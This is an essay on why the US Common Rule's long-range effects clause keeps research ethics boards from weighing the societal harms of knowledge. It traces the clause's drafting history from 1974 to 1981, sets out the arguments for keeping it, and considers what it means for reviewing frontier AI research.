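# Why research ethics review leaves out the societal effects of knowledge, and what that means for reviewing frontier AI research

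## What research ethics boards review and what they leave out

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee at a US research institution that must approve certain studies on people before they start. IRBs work under the Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal departments and agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) version is at title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule is meant to protect the people researchers study. One sentence in it, the long-range effects clause, excludes from IRB review the harm to everyone else from what the research may later make possible.

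The clause dates from 1981, long before concerns about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Most of those concerns are about what happens after the research succeeds. Whether anyone should weigh those effects beforehand, and who should do it, depends partly on what the existing review system covers.

### The board and its powers

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in a scientific field, at least one must work mainly outside science, and at least one must have no tie to the institution through their own job or a relative's. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in its review. Boards can invite specialists, who have no vote. Together, the members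 must know the relevant law, the institution's commitments and the standards of professional conduct, but the regulation does not require any of them to know about security, labor markets or foreign policy.

A board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. Approval requires a majority of the members present at a meeting that most of the board attends. If the board rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. A single experienced reviewer can approve some minimal-risk studies, but only the full board can reject them. Riskier studies must be reviewed again at least once a year. The board effectively has a veto over federally funded studies that need approval, because they may not begin until the institution has certified that a board approved them.

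To approve a study, the board must find that:

- the design exposes subjects to no unnecessary risk;
- the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to the importance of the expected knowledge;
- the selection of subjects is fair;
- the investigators will seek informed consent and document it, unless the rules allow a waiver;
- where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data for safety and for protecting privacy.

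Subjects vulnerable to coercion, such as children and prisoners, need extra safeguards. Every item on the list concerns the people in the study except the importance of the knowledge, which is a benefit to everybody.

### The long-range effects clause

HHS regulations require a board to weigh the risks of research against its benefits (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)). Under the same provision, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the research risks for which it is responsible. The only example given is the possible effect of research on public policy.

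The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) has the same words. So does the Justice Department's version in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, current to July 14, 2026, except that it uses "for example" in place of "e.g." The wording may change, because HHS has listed a revision of the Common Rule among its regulatory priorities, possibly with wider exemptions. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) described the new rule as still forthcoming on September 20, 2026.

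The federal government's own handbook for boards, the *Institutional Review Board Guidebook*, illustrates the clause with research on associative memory, the capacity to link one thing with another in the mind. Advertisers might use the findings to develop new ways of encouraging "arguably harmful consumer behaviors". Suppose that the study is an ordinary one, in which volunteers learn pairs of words and try to recall them a day later. The board's accounts would look roughly like this:

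| | What the board may count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Stress during the tests; embarrassment at a poor score; a leak of scores that hint at a memory disorder | Harm to shoppers whom advertisers later steer with techniques built on the findings |
| Benefits | Any help to the volunteers; the importance of understanding memory better, including its promise for teaching or for treating memory loss | No matching exclusion |

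Better teaching and manipulative advertising can both result from the same finding, if other people apply it, perhaps years later. A board can count the better teaching in the study's favor, but it cannot count the manipulative advertising against it. A board that followed the regulation exactly could therefore approve a study whose likely uses did more harm than good, as long as the volunteers were safe and the knowledge was important.

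The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, which advises HHS, called this an "asymmetric consideration of risk and benefit" in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). The committee found the same asymmetry in the consent rules. Investigators must tell a prospective subject about foreseeable risks to the subject, but about benefits "to the subject or to others". Our memory volunteer would hear that the study may help patients, but no rule requires anyone to mention the advertisers.

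The clause excludes long-range effects from the risks a board considers, but it does not require the board to assume that people will use the knowledge well. In principle, a board could still consider societal harm indirectly, by judging a finding less important because its likeliest users are advertisers. Few boards probably read the clause that way. SACHRP expected most of them to read it broadly, as ruling out protection against harms to groups from profiling or entrenched bias.

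### Harm from conduct and downstream harm

Harm from conduct is harm that researchers cause to subjects or bystanders by carrying out a study. Downstream harm arises later, when someone applies the knowledge or uses the product of the research.

*Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a summary by HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) of a workshop it held, describes a case of the former. A professor of organizational behavior wrote to 200 leading restaurants in one city, falsely claiming that a diner had suffered severe food poisoning, to see how managers would respond. Chefs and waiters could have lost their jobs because of the letters, regardless of what the professor learned or whether the results were published. The advertisers' use of the memory findings is downstream harm, which occurs outside the laboratory and affects people who have probably never heard of the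 study.

The rules protect bystanders less than subjects. The approval criteria do not mention bystanders, although boards must have a procedure for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". SACHRP nonetheless found that many boards routinely consider bystanders. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommended that all boards do so when the risk is more than minimal, and used the long-range effects clause to mark where that duty should end.

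The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) judged which harms a board should consider by their "causal proximity", or how directly and immediately they stem from the research. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with a record of juvenile offenses. The study or its results could stigmatize the families of such teenagers. SACHRP treated that as a direct effect, which a board can reduce by asking for changes to the design or to how the researchers release their results. The results might also lead officials to put such families under surveillance, or to force the boys into prevention programs run like boot camps. The committee called these outcomes speculative and contingent, and placed them outside the board's concern.

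A board's remit therefore extends past the end of the experiment. It includes stigma that follows publication, even though that stigma comes from the findings and not from anything the researchers did to the boys. But SACHRP also accepted that a harm can be "highly probable but causally remote". For example, after a study of a cluster of adolescent suicides, an insurer might refuse life cover to the families. The committee classed that harm as remote, even if a board could foresee it, because it depends on a chain of further events. On this reading, a board may have to disregard a harm it fully expects if someone else's decision comes between the research and the injury. SACHRP's papers were only advisory, but they are the fullest account from inside the system of where a board's remit ends.

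### Why most frontier AI research never reaches a board

Research ethics boards do not review the societal effects of research that makes AI systems more capable. There are three separate reasons for this, and any one of them would be enough to exclude those effects.

Frontier AI research usually has no human subjects. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator gathers information, either by intervening or interacting with the person or by working with identifiable private information. A team that designs a new training method and tests the resulting model on programming problems does neither, so an ethics board has no reason to review its work.

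Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about other people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) reported in *ESR* that boards such as the one at Stanford, their own university, do not count a study as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm and not human behavior. SACHRP thought it a mistake to put so much weight on the word "about", but it reached a similar result through the regulation's exemptions. The regulation exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. It also exempts research on private information if the investigator records it so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, does not contact the people and does not try to re-identify them. The committee concluded that these exemptions could cover much AI research, and that the rest would probably count as minimal risk, qualify for expedited review and need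 no consent. It was uneasy about this, and described much AI research as compliant but not necessarily protective enough.

Some universities now interpret the review rules more strictly. The University of Washington, for example, sends some AI research on de-identified data to its ethics board because someone might work out whose data it is. This addresses a risk to people in the data set but does not protect people affected by the finished system.

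Some AI studies clearly do count as research on human subjects. A developer that recruits volunteers to test whether a chatbot can change their political views, or help them through a laboratory procedure, is interacting with living people and collecting information about them. Whether an ethics board must review such a study depends on who funds and who regulates the work.

**AI research is often privately funded.** Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) wrote in *Broadening the Ethical Scope* that only publicly funded research must undergo review, and that private money pays for most machine-learning applications in health care. The first claim is nearly right as a summary of the law. The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It defines an institution as "any public or private entity", so being a company does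 not by itself exempt an organization. A company that takes a federal grant to run an experiment on people needs a board to review that experiment, just as a university would.

Companies can also come under review without receiving public money. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own IRB regulation, which covers the clinical trials it oversees even when a private sponsor pays for them. A firm that tests a diagnostic AI on patients in such a trial needs a board's approval. The FDA's regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, contains the long-range effects clause in almost identical words, so the board considers risks to patients in the trial but has no more authority than other boards to weigh what happens if hospitals later use the tool badly. Firms may also choose review, as Microsoft Research did in 2013 when it set up an ethics review program that, according to Levi and colleagues,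 takes a wider view than most IRBs. The Common Rule also leaves in place any state law that gives subjects more protection.

Outside those cases, a company that trains a model with its own money has no duty under the Common Rule, even if it experiments on its users. The gap is much older than the AI industry. The advocacy group Public Citizen recalled questionable research in weight-loss centers and in dentists' and psychotherapists' offices that the federal office then in charge could not stop because the regulations didn't cover it.

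The main risks of frontier AI research come from how its results are used later. Suppose a university uses a federal grant to test how well a chatbot persuades volunteers to change their minds about a tax. An ethics board reviews the study because it has human subjects and federal funding. The board can ask whether the volunteers know they are talking to a machine, whether the conversation might distress them, and who will see the transcripts. But it is not supposed to count the possibility that a political campaign could later run the same chatbot on millions of voters as a risk of the research.

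Elisa Hurley, then executive director of the research ethics association PRIM&R, argued in its *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022) that the serious danger from an AI system is to the people it is used on. In her view, the people whose data go into the system usually face a fairly low risk, chiefly that someone might re-identify them. She cited a program that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. Its designers used past health care spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients had spent less because they had less access to care, so the program rated them as less needy than they were. Protecting the people in the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the harm came from the choice of measure and fell on patients the program assessed later.

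Hurley's example is an error that a careful reviewer might have caught. Levi and colleagues added harms that can occur even when a system works as its makers intended, such as misuse by malicious actors and job losses. These harms are the central concerns with frontier models, and the clause covers all of them.

Closing one gap would therefore not close the others. If Congress extended the Common Rule to every private laboratory, most work on new models would still involve no human subjects. If Congress also counted everyone whose writing a model learns from as a human subject, boards would have much more research to review, but the clause would still direct them to disregard what the finished model might do.

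## How the exclusion came to be written, 1974 to 1981

The long-range effects clause began in 1978 as a remark in an advisory commission's commentary. Federal officials moved it into a draft regulation in 1979 and reworded it in the final rule of 1981. They gave a brief reason for clarifying the wording but none for the exclusion itself. Most explanations of why boards must disregard downstream harm are therefore inferences from the drafts and the circumstances in which they were written.

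### Rules about risk to the subject

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the predecessor of HHS, issued its first formal regulations on human subjects on May 30, 1974. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (2009), by the historian Zachary Schrag, traces them to medical scandals. The worst was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed the effects of syphilis on 399 African American men for forty years without offering them treatment. After the press exposed the study in 1972, HEW officials wanted to issue their own regulations before Congress imposed some.

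The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's central test concerned research subjects, like the people harmed at Tuskegee. A committee had to find that the benefits to a subject, or "the importance of the knowledge to be gained", outweighed the risks to that subject. In the preamble to its *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974), the department reported that some commenters wanted to add "or by the potential benefit to society". It declined, calling the suggested changes to the test "more admonitory than substantive". It probably thought the importance of the knowledge already covered society's gain. None of the suggestions it listed would have counted a potential loss to society, although one commenter wanted experiments to show "decent respect for the opinion of mankind".

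The 1974 rules left some room for wider concerns. A committee had to be able to judge whether a proposal was acceptable in terms of community attitudes. Critics called such attitudes vague and fluctuating, and doubted that anyone could represent them. HEW kept the requirement, explaining that "community" meant the larger community the institution served.

Some boards also read the definition of risk as covering the harm of living under a bad policy. A subject at risk was anyone who might suffer physical, psychological or social injury "as a consequence of participation as a subject". If a study of welfare led to a harsher welfare law, its subjects would have to live under that law like everyone else, and a board could call this a social injury to them. This reading strained the definition, because the law would have applied to them whether or not they had taken part.

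In June 1976 HEW's secretary, David Mathews, stated in his *Secretary's Interpretation of "Subject at Risk"* that the regulations had never been meant to protect people from the effects of research "directed at social or economic changes". He had in mind trials that required some welfare recipients but not others to work, report their income more often, accept smaller benefits or pay part of their medical bills. Mathews compared these burdens with the daily life of an average American, who has to work for a living. By that standard, a trial that required a welfare recipient to work did not put that person "at risk".

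Mathews was writing about the effects of the experiment itself. A family that loses part of its benefit because researchers assigned it to the less generous group is harmed by the conduct of the research, and he excluded even that harm. He did not discuss what would happen if the government later cut everyone's benefits because of the results, which is the kind of effect the 1981 clause covers.

### The National Commission's comment

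In July 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research and required it to study institutional review boards, among other topics. The commission supported a survey of board members, investigators and research subjects at 61 institutions, held three public hearings, and finished its report on the boards in September 1978. HEW published the report that November as *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978).

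The commission wrote short recommendations for HEW to turn into regulations and followed each with a longer comment. Recommendation 4(D) asked boards to weigh risks against benefits, much as they do now, but the commission mentioned long-range effects only in the comment.

The commission explained there that a board should consider only the risks and benefits "that may result from the conduct of the research". Its example was patients who would receive an established therapy whether or not they joined a study. The risks of that therapy are not risks of the research, so a board should not count them. The commission then said a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research either, such as effects on "public policy affecting a segment of the population".

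It wrote that those effects might still be relevant to an institution's own decision about whether to host the research, and that the board "may advise institutional authorities in such cases". Under this scheme, a university could have refused to host a study because the findings might lead a city to evict poor tenants. The board could have warned the university's president of that danger, but it could not itself have rejected the study on that ground.

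Under the same comment, boards also should not block a study that posed no significant risk to its subjects merely because they thought the science was of marginal importance. The commission evidently wanted boards to use their veto to protect subjects and was wary of other uses.

The report's opening pages may help explain why it left out downstream harm. The commission described research ethics as a balance between society's interest in protecting the rights of subjects and its interest in developing knowledge that can benefit them or "society as a whole". It did not include society's interest in avoiding harm from that knowledge. SACHRP's 2022 complaint about the asymmetry between risks and benefits applies to this description as well as to the later regulation.

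### From comment to regulation

HEW published its draft, *Proposed Regulations Amending Basic HEW Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects*, on August 14, 1979. The draft made the exclusion part of the regulation and widened it. A board was not to consider "possible effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it was responsible for. HEW had removed the word "long-range", the example about public policy and the passage on advising the institution.

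HEW did not point out any of these changes. It said only that its draft would implement recommendations 4(A) to 4(D) "in their entirety", although the recommendations had not included the exclusion. On board membership, by contrast, it told readers that it had added several of the commission's comments to the draft for clarity.

Removing "long-range" made a practical difference. Suppose a hospital studies whether its wards can run safely with fewer nurses at night, and plans to cut the night shift a month later if the results look good. Any patients who suffer after the cut are harmed by an application of the findings, and that harm is both near and foreseeable. The board would have had to disregard it under the 1979 draft, but could have argued under the commission's wording that a month is not long-range. Neither the commission nor the department ever defined how long "long-range" was.

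The final rule appeared on January 26, 1981, after HEW had become HHS. In *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy for the Protection of Human Research* (1981), the department restored "long-range" and the example of public policy, but not the words about a segment of the population or the board's role as an adviser.

| Text | Effects the board should leave out | Example | Who may weigh them instead |
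|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation 4(D), 1978 | None mentioned | None | Not addressed |
| Commission's comment on 4(D), 1978 | Possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge | Public policy affecting a segment of the population | The institution, with the board's advice |
| HEW's draft, August 1979 | All possible effects of applying the knowledge | None | Not addressed |
| HHS's final rule, January 1981 | Possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge | Public policy | Not addressed in the clause |

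An institution could still refuse research because of its likely effects on society. Section 46.112 of the final rule allowed officials to disapprove a study the board had approved, but not to approve one it had rejected. The section called for "appropriate" further review and set no other limit on the officials' reasons. The exclusion clause also didn't prevent a board from writing to those officials about such effects. But board members who read only the regulation would not have known that the commission had expected them to pass these concerns on.

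The final rule of 1981 also gave community attitudes less weight. HEW's draft had kept them among the standards for judging whether proposals were acceptable. The final rule mentioned them only in describing the board's membership, which had to be diverse enough to bring "sensitivity to such issues as community attitudes".

### The public comments and the department's reply

The department received more than 500 comments in total on the commission's report and the 1979 draft. Over a third dealt with the requirements for review and approval. Most of these commenters objected to at least one requirement, often to continuing review or the idea that boards should judge scientific methods.

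The exclusion drew much less attention. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that a few commenters found it unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed that boards should not consider long-range effects. The department did not name the commenters or report their arguments. The word "long-range" in its summary did not appear in the draft. Some commenters may have had the commission's report in mind, or the department may have been describing the draft loosely.

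The department gave reasons in its reply for many of its other decisions. It defended continuing review by saying that a board can't protect subjects without knowing how a study is going. It wanted to hear about suspended studies because it was obliged to examine problems in publicly funded research. It dropped the requirement that boards judge scientific methods because peer review already did that.

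HHS said that weighing risks and benefits helps a board decide whether a study is acceptable and whether subjects will learn enough to make their own choice. It then acknowledged that commenters had been confused and said it had "clarified its intent in the regulations". It advised boards to consider the risks and benefits of conducting the research "and not the possible long-range effects of research on public policy". HHS thus repeated the exclusion without giving a reason for it. It did not say that another body was better placed to weigh such effects, although it had said that peer review was better placed to assess scientific methods.

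HHS also made the clause look more like the commission's own proposal than it was. Its summary of the recommendations placed the exclusion in parentheses after the test of reasonable risk, as though the commission had put it there, and the department then announced that it had adopted the recommendations. HHS had turned a comment into a rule and left out half of the comment, but anyone who read only the 1981 notice would have concluded that it was following the commission.

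The reply and the regulation also differ on benefits. Under the reply, boards were to set aside effects on public policy when evaluating "risks and benefits to subjects", which suggests they were to treat good and bad effects alike. The regulation excludes only the risks. If HHS had used the reply's wording in the regulation, boards might have had to ignore the good policies a study could lead to as well as the bad ones, although they could still have counted the importance of the knowledge.

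The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its parallel rule a day later, on January 27. Two commenters had asked it to clarify the same test. FDA officials answered that a board had to consider only risks that "relate to the particular human subjects involved in the investigation". This is the closest either agency came to giving a reason. It implies that boards exist to protect subjects and that harm to other people is outside their job, but it does not explain why a board that notices a danger to others should disregard it.

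### Possible reasons for the exclusion

The National Research Act of 1974, which created the commission, supports the explanation that the exclusion followed from the boards' purpose. It called for boards to review research "in order to protect the rights of the human subjects". Officials could also have been reluctant to let boards rule on the welfare of society because HHS was cautious about its authority. In 1981 it abandoned a plan to require review of research it did not fund, partly because its general counsel had found no clear statutory mandate for that requirement. Neither HHS nor the FDA gave this reason for the exclusion, however, and the general counsel's advice was about research HHS did not fund.

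The commission's comment suggests that it may also have been trying to count only the harms a study causes. It discussed long-range effects right after therapies that patients would receive anyway, as if harms from neither should be attributed to the study. But the cases differ, because a patient who would have taken a drug anyway runs no extra risk from it by joining the study, while a policy based on a study's findings may never have existed without the study. If the commission was reasoning from causation, it also needed to explain why a legislature's later decision relieves the researchers of responsibility, and it did not do so in the comment.

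Mathews's 1976 interpretation may also have had some influence, but this is a guess, because no document connects it with the commission's comment. He and the commission were both concerned with public policy, and both wanted to narrow what counted as a risk. But HEW had another way to keep trials of new welfare rules out of board review. In 1979 it proposed to exempt large-scale research on the effects of social or economic change, and on ways of delivering or paying for health services. A trial covered by that exemption would not have needed the long-range effects clause.

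The legal scholar Robert Schwartz, who argued in 1983 for reforming the clause, gave the most specific explanation. He inferred that its drafters wanted to keep boards out of disputes such as the one over race and IQ. In the 1970s scholars were arguing over whether genes explained differences in average test scores between racial groups. A study of that question might pose little risk to the people tested, but its findings might encourage officials to cut spending on the lower-scoring group's schools. A board that could consider such effects would have had to take a side in the dispute before the research began.

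The commission's example fits this account well. Policy "affecting a segment of the population" fairly describes what opponents of the IQ research feared. The worry about politics on boards was also old. Schrag found that social scientists had been warning since 1966 that local committees might be biased.

There is also evidence against Schwartz's theory. Neither the commission's comment nor HHS's explanation of the clause mentions race or intelligence. The phrase about a segment of the population would apply equally well to welfare recipients, prisoners or the elderly. If the commission wanted to protect unpopular research from campus politics, it is strange that it left administrators free to refuse such research and invited boards to advise them. A defender of Schwartz could answer that federal rules required the board's approval, whereas a university that refused research would be making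 its own choice. The commission may have cared more about keeping politics out of the federal requirement than out of universities. That would reconcile the theory with the text, but it is another inference.

The bioethicist Robert Veatch said he could not tell what the clause was supposed to exclude. His difficulty is understandable, because the commission gave one example, HEW removed it, and HHS restored a shorter version that could refer to almost any effect on policy.

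The documents best support the explanation based on the boards' purpose. The commission limited boards to the risks of conducting research, the FDA limited them to risks to the subjects, and the statute spoke of subjects' rights. This explains where the line falls, but not why anyone thought in 1978 that boards needed to be told about it. The controversy over race and IQ could have prompted the comment, as could the boards that were already counting life under a bad policy as a risk to the subject, whatever the study's topic. The transcripts of the commission's public deliberations are an obvious place to look for a reason given at the time, as is the work of Robert Levine, a physician who wrote on research ethics and advised the commission as a special consultant.

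### The revisions of 1991 and 2018

The 1981 rule applied only to research that HHS funded, though other agencies could choose to follow it. HEW had noted in 1979 that most of the 22 federal agencies conducting or supporting research on people already used its regulations in whole or in part.

The Common Rule turned this voluntary practice into a shared regulation. It took effect on August 19, 1991, according to the Federal Register notice, and Schrag counted seventeen agencies that had adopted it by the time he wrote. It included the long-range effects clause, which HHS had written for its own grants and which now applied to research sponsored by much of the federal government.

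The agencies published their next major revision, the *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in January 2017. This revision, usually called the 2018 rule, kept the clause almost word for word. Neither revision restored the commission's words about a segment of the population or its advice that a board could take such concerns to the institution.

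## The case for keeping societal effects out of review

The drafters gave little reason for the exclusion, so its defenders have had to supply their own reasons. Two of them address the long-range effects clause directly. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which defends academic freedom, discussed it in a passage of *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, a report it prepared after meeting with six scholarly societies in 1999 and 2000. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the fuller case in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007).

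Most other critics on this side object to IRBs in general. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, attacked the boards as censors, most bluntly in the title of *Censoring research* (1980). The legal scholar Philip Hamburger made that charge a constitutional argument in *The New Censorship* (2004), and Schrag asks in his history whether the rules should ever have covered interviews and surveys. All three wrote about boards meant to protect research subjects. In *Science Is the Thing*, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) complain mainly of delay and overreach, although in one passage they object to boards that ignore the clause. These critics' arguments apply to societal effects only by extension. If review for harm to a few hundred subjects restricts inquiry, review for harm to everyone would presumably restrict it more.

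### Boards would have to take sides in politics

Social research can easily affect policy. The AAUP's examples were studies of homicide rates in large cities, the religious beliefs of federal judges, the performance of the armed forces in the Gulf War, and folk doctors in immigrant communities. A board cannot call an effect on policy harmful without deciding which policies are good, and people disagree about that.

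In the case of the folk doctors, one board member might fear that the findings would help prosecutors shut the healers down, and another that hospitals would start deferring to the healers and leave patients untreated. Because the board has a veto, permission to do the research would depend on the political opinion of whichever member prevailed. The AAUP concluded that boards that tried to predict such effects "would almost certainly be drawn into political controversies", which would damage both the research and the boards' credibility.

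The AAUP also worried about self-censorship. The regulation already requires boards to judge how important a study's findings will be, and the AAUP thought that such a vague test might lead scholars to choose safer topics. A test of societal harm would be at least as vague. The AAUP's evidence, which it admitted was anecdotal, came from informal surveys by professional associations. Some of the about 200 professors in those surveys reported that students had turned away from research that needed a board's approval.

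Pool's objection grew out of a 1975 case in which MIT's review board told one of his colleagues not to interview activists who were breaking the law to resist school busing in Boston, because someone might use the interviews against the activists. According to Schrag, Pool was outraged that a university would block research on such an important topic, and came to see the federal rules as an attack on free speech. Charles McCarthy, the official who oversaw the rules, later mocked him for thinking they were "about to lay waste to the First Amendment".

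Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's review board, was more moderate. He accepted that questions could humiliate or upset people, but called such harm "the necessary price for a free society". He wanted no prior review of research on competent adults unless it deceived them, intruded on their persons, or withheld resources they needed or were used to. Twelve scholarly and education associations endorsed a proposal to write his test into the regulations. The test would give boards no grounds to review what others might do with the findings.

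Hamburger compared board approval to the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England, where the Star Chamber required people to get permission before they printed anything. He argued that people are ordinarily free to speak unless they break a known law, whereas licensing requires them to get permission first. His example was a professor at the University of Illinois who wrote a literary essay about teaching a creative writing class. The chair of the university's review board threatened to prevent its publication, and backed down only after the professor's colleagues intervened. Hamburger thinks the First Amendment forbids such licensing even when its purpose is to protect research subjects. A board that also weighed the effects of findings would be even more like the Star Chamber, since it would be judging what people might do after reading the results.

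Other lawyers and scholars disputed the constitutional claim:

- The AAUP answered that nobody has a right to federal research money without conditions, and that peer review of grant proposals is also a form of prior review.
- John Robertson, whose *Dire warnings and baseless fears* (1980) appeared in the same volume as Pool's article, held that the First Amendment gives only limited protection against conditions on funding.
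- Harold Edgar, a colleague of Hamburger's, pointed out that the amendment restrains the state and not private universities. Hamburger replied, according to Columbia Law School's *Hamburger's Research Highlights First Amendment Erosions*, that the conditions universities accept in return for federal grants amount to state action.

In *Victims in Our Own Minds?* (2007), the sociologist Laura Stark defended the purpose of the rules, arguing that officials had meant them to protect people's right not to be researched, even when everyone thought the research was harmless. She also distrusted the horror stories about review boards, because nobody tells stories about a board that works well.

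One reply to the argument about politics is that excluding societal effects does not keep boards out of political controversies. In Pool's own case, MIT's board blocked the busing interviews to protect the people interviewed, which the clause allows. Another reply is that a reviewer who could only advise would restrict inquiry much less than one with a veto. The argument depends on the claim that reviewers free to weigh societal effects would treat research differently according to its politics, often enough to stop or deter good work. Morris and colleagues cite two former chairs of a board at the University of Redlands who say that some board members already treat research differently according to its politics.

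### Nobody can forecast what people will do with knowledge

Refusing permission for research because of its predicted effects is reasonable only if the prediction is fairly reliable. How people use a finding depends on who reads it, what else they know by then and what they want, and none of this is settled when a researcher submits a proposal. Hausman mentions research on Arab culture that influenced how American military personnel interrogated suspected terrorists. Someone reviewing a proposal for a book about Arab culture would have had little reason to predict that use.

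Boards already find it hard to forecast harm to subjects. The AAUP quoted a federal bioethics commission, which observed that the chance of harm from drawing blood is well known, but the chance of psychological, social, economic or legal harm is often very hard to determine. Those harms at least happen to identifiable people, unlike downstream harm. The AAUP held that debate about what research means for policy should come after the research, when there are findings to discuss.

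The problem with this argument is that boards also have to forecast when they judge the importance of a study's findings in advance. If a board cannot foresee that a study of memory will lead to manipulative advertising, it cannot foresee that the study will lead to better teaching either. The AAUP was at least consistent, since it called the duty to judge importance "a baffling assignment". Hausman defended counting the benefits of knowledge but not its harms as a working presumption. He read the regulation as telling boards to presume that scientific knowledge is good, which keeps their task manageable. He doubted that the drafters believed this was always true, and suggested that people might be better off if scientists had never learned to make nuclear weapons.

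The factual claim is that reviewers' forecasts of harm would be too poor to act on. That is probably truer of some research than others. A study of how people remember pairs of words could have almost any use, but a method for making a nerve agent more stable has far fewer likely uses.

### Boards lack the expertise and the mandate

The AAUP found that one board, at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had thirty-six members, only one of them a psychologist. It recommended at least three social scientists on any board that reviews social science, because medical researchers tended to apply the standards of clinical trials to oral history. Its *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013) repeated an earlier doubt that board members are particularly well equipped to judge how safely a researcher stores data. Both complaints concerned the ordinary work of protecting subjects, and a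 board that struggles with that work is unlikely to do better at judging how a discovery will affect employment or war.

Hausman thought the lack of a mandate was more serious. Even good research can help some people and hurt others, so anyone who decides which research may go ahead is also deciding how to distribute its benefits and harms. He held that people who bear a risk should have some say in it. Research subjects have a say because they can refuse to take part, but people affected later by the findings usually have no such choice. A board attached to one university does not represent them. It also cannot make policy, because boards have no formal way to coordinate their decisions, and the United States had about four thousand of them in 2000.

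Boards would also review only some of the research whose findings can hurt people. Findings from research on plants or nanotechnology can do as much harm as findings from research on volunteers, but plant and nanotechnology research never comes before an IRB. Hausman saw no reason to regulate the two kinds of findings differently.

Hausman described a case at the University of Wisconsin in which doctors wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a patient dying of liver failure. They expected the patient's body to reject the organ, but hoped it would keep the patient alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might introduce a new infectious disease into the human population. The university's board confined itself to the patient's interests, as the regulation required, but only after hearing that others had been alerted to the wider risk.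 Hausman agreed that somebody had to consider this harm from conduct, but thought that an IRB was the wrong body to do so.

This argument is about who should review research, and it leaves open whether anyone should. Hausman saw "a serious need for protections to third parties" and wanted representative institutions to set the policy, which he said they had not yet done. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that researchers have a responsibility to foresee and prevent harm to groups, but reject large changes to IRBs as the way to achieve this.

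The claim that boards could not acquire the missing expertise and authority would need testing. Expertise looks easier to supply than authority. Schrag reports that as early as 1966, the Society for the Study of Social Problems suggested national panels of experts as an alternative to local committees. Such panels would know more than a university board, but the public would not have elected them either.

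### Other people decide how to apply the findings

The fourth argument is common sense to many researchers, though none of these writers sets it out in full. Findings harm outsiders only when somebody acts on them. Before a welfare study can lead to lower benefits, legislators have to vote for the cut, and voters can remove them for it. A regulator who relies on bad evidence can be taken to court, as can a firm that sells a dangerous product. These people also decide after seeing the results, whereas a review board would have to decide before there were any. On this view, society should control how findings are used rather than the research itself.

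Hamburger makes a historical version of the argument, writing that freedom from licensing always rested on the assumption that government could protect society's interests after publication.

Boards look less accountable by comparison. Morris and colleagues propose ten principles for reforming them, which they call the Mudd Code. Under the code, boards would record their deliberations and open them to the public, reviewers would sign their comments, and each institution would publish yearly figures on how long approval takes. Morris and colleagues wanted these changes to help investigators who face delays and unexplained demands. But the boards' secrecy would be harder to defend if they also decided what knowledge society could safely have.

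The argument is weakest where people can use knowledge to cause harm without needing approval from anyone accountable. It assumes that some later institution will notice the danger in time and have the power to prevent it. That is plausible for changes in welfare policy, which need legislation, but much less plausible for a technique that a few people can use in private and whose effects nobody can reverse. For example, a group could build a weapon from a published method without asking anyone, and the method would still be known even if a government later banned the weapon.

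### A board with more to weigh protects subjects less

Board members have limited time, and considering a study's distant effects would leave them less of it for protecting the people in the study. Hausman feared that boards would be swamped if they had to protect outsiders from research in general. He also saw a conflict of standards. Volunteers can knowingly accept a risk and may get something in return, but outsiders have no choice and get no compensation, so they need stricter protection. A board that handled both would probably apply one standard to everyone.

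Federal officials had made a related point decades earlier, though about low-risk studies rather than societal effects. Schrag quotes Donald Chalkley of the National Institutes of Health, who warned in 1973 that regulating all behavioral research like risky medical experiments would "unnecessarily dilute the attention" given to serious problems in clinical work. In 1979 Peter Hamilton, a government lawyer, called most surveys innocuous and said reviewing them all would probably distract boards from riskier research.

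The National Commission's survey of boards gave these officials some support. Schrag reports that only three of 2,039 projects had involved a breach of confidentiality that harmed or embarrassed a subject, and that four of 729 behavioral projects had reported harmful effects. These figures suggest that boards spent much of their time on studies that seldom did subjects any known harm.

The survey figures do not show that review was unnecessary, because they include no comparison with similar projects that went ahead without review. McCarthy argued in 1980 that documented abuses in this kind of research were rare because the review policy had worked. Schrag objected that McCarthy was treating a correlation as a cause. Schrag was right that McCarthy had not proved his point, but the figures cannot refute McCarthy's explanation either.

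The survey counted only harms to subjects, so it did not measure downstream harm. A memory study that left its volunteers unharmed would have counted as harmless, even if advertisers used its findings ten years later to mislead millions of shoppers. The low counts therefore don't show whether societal harm from research is rare or common.

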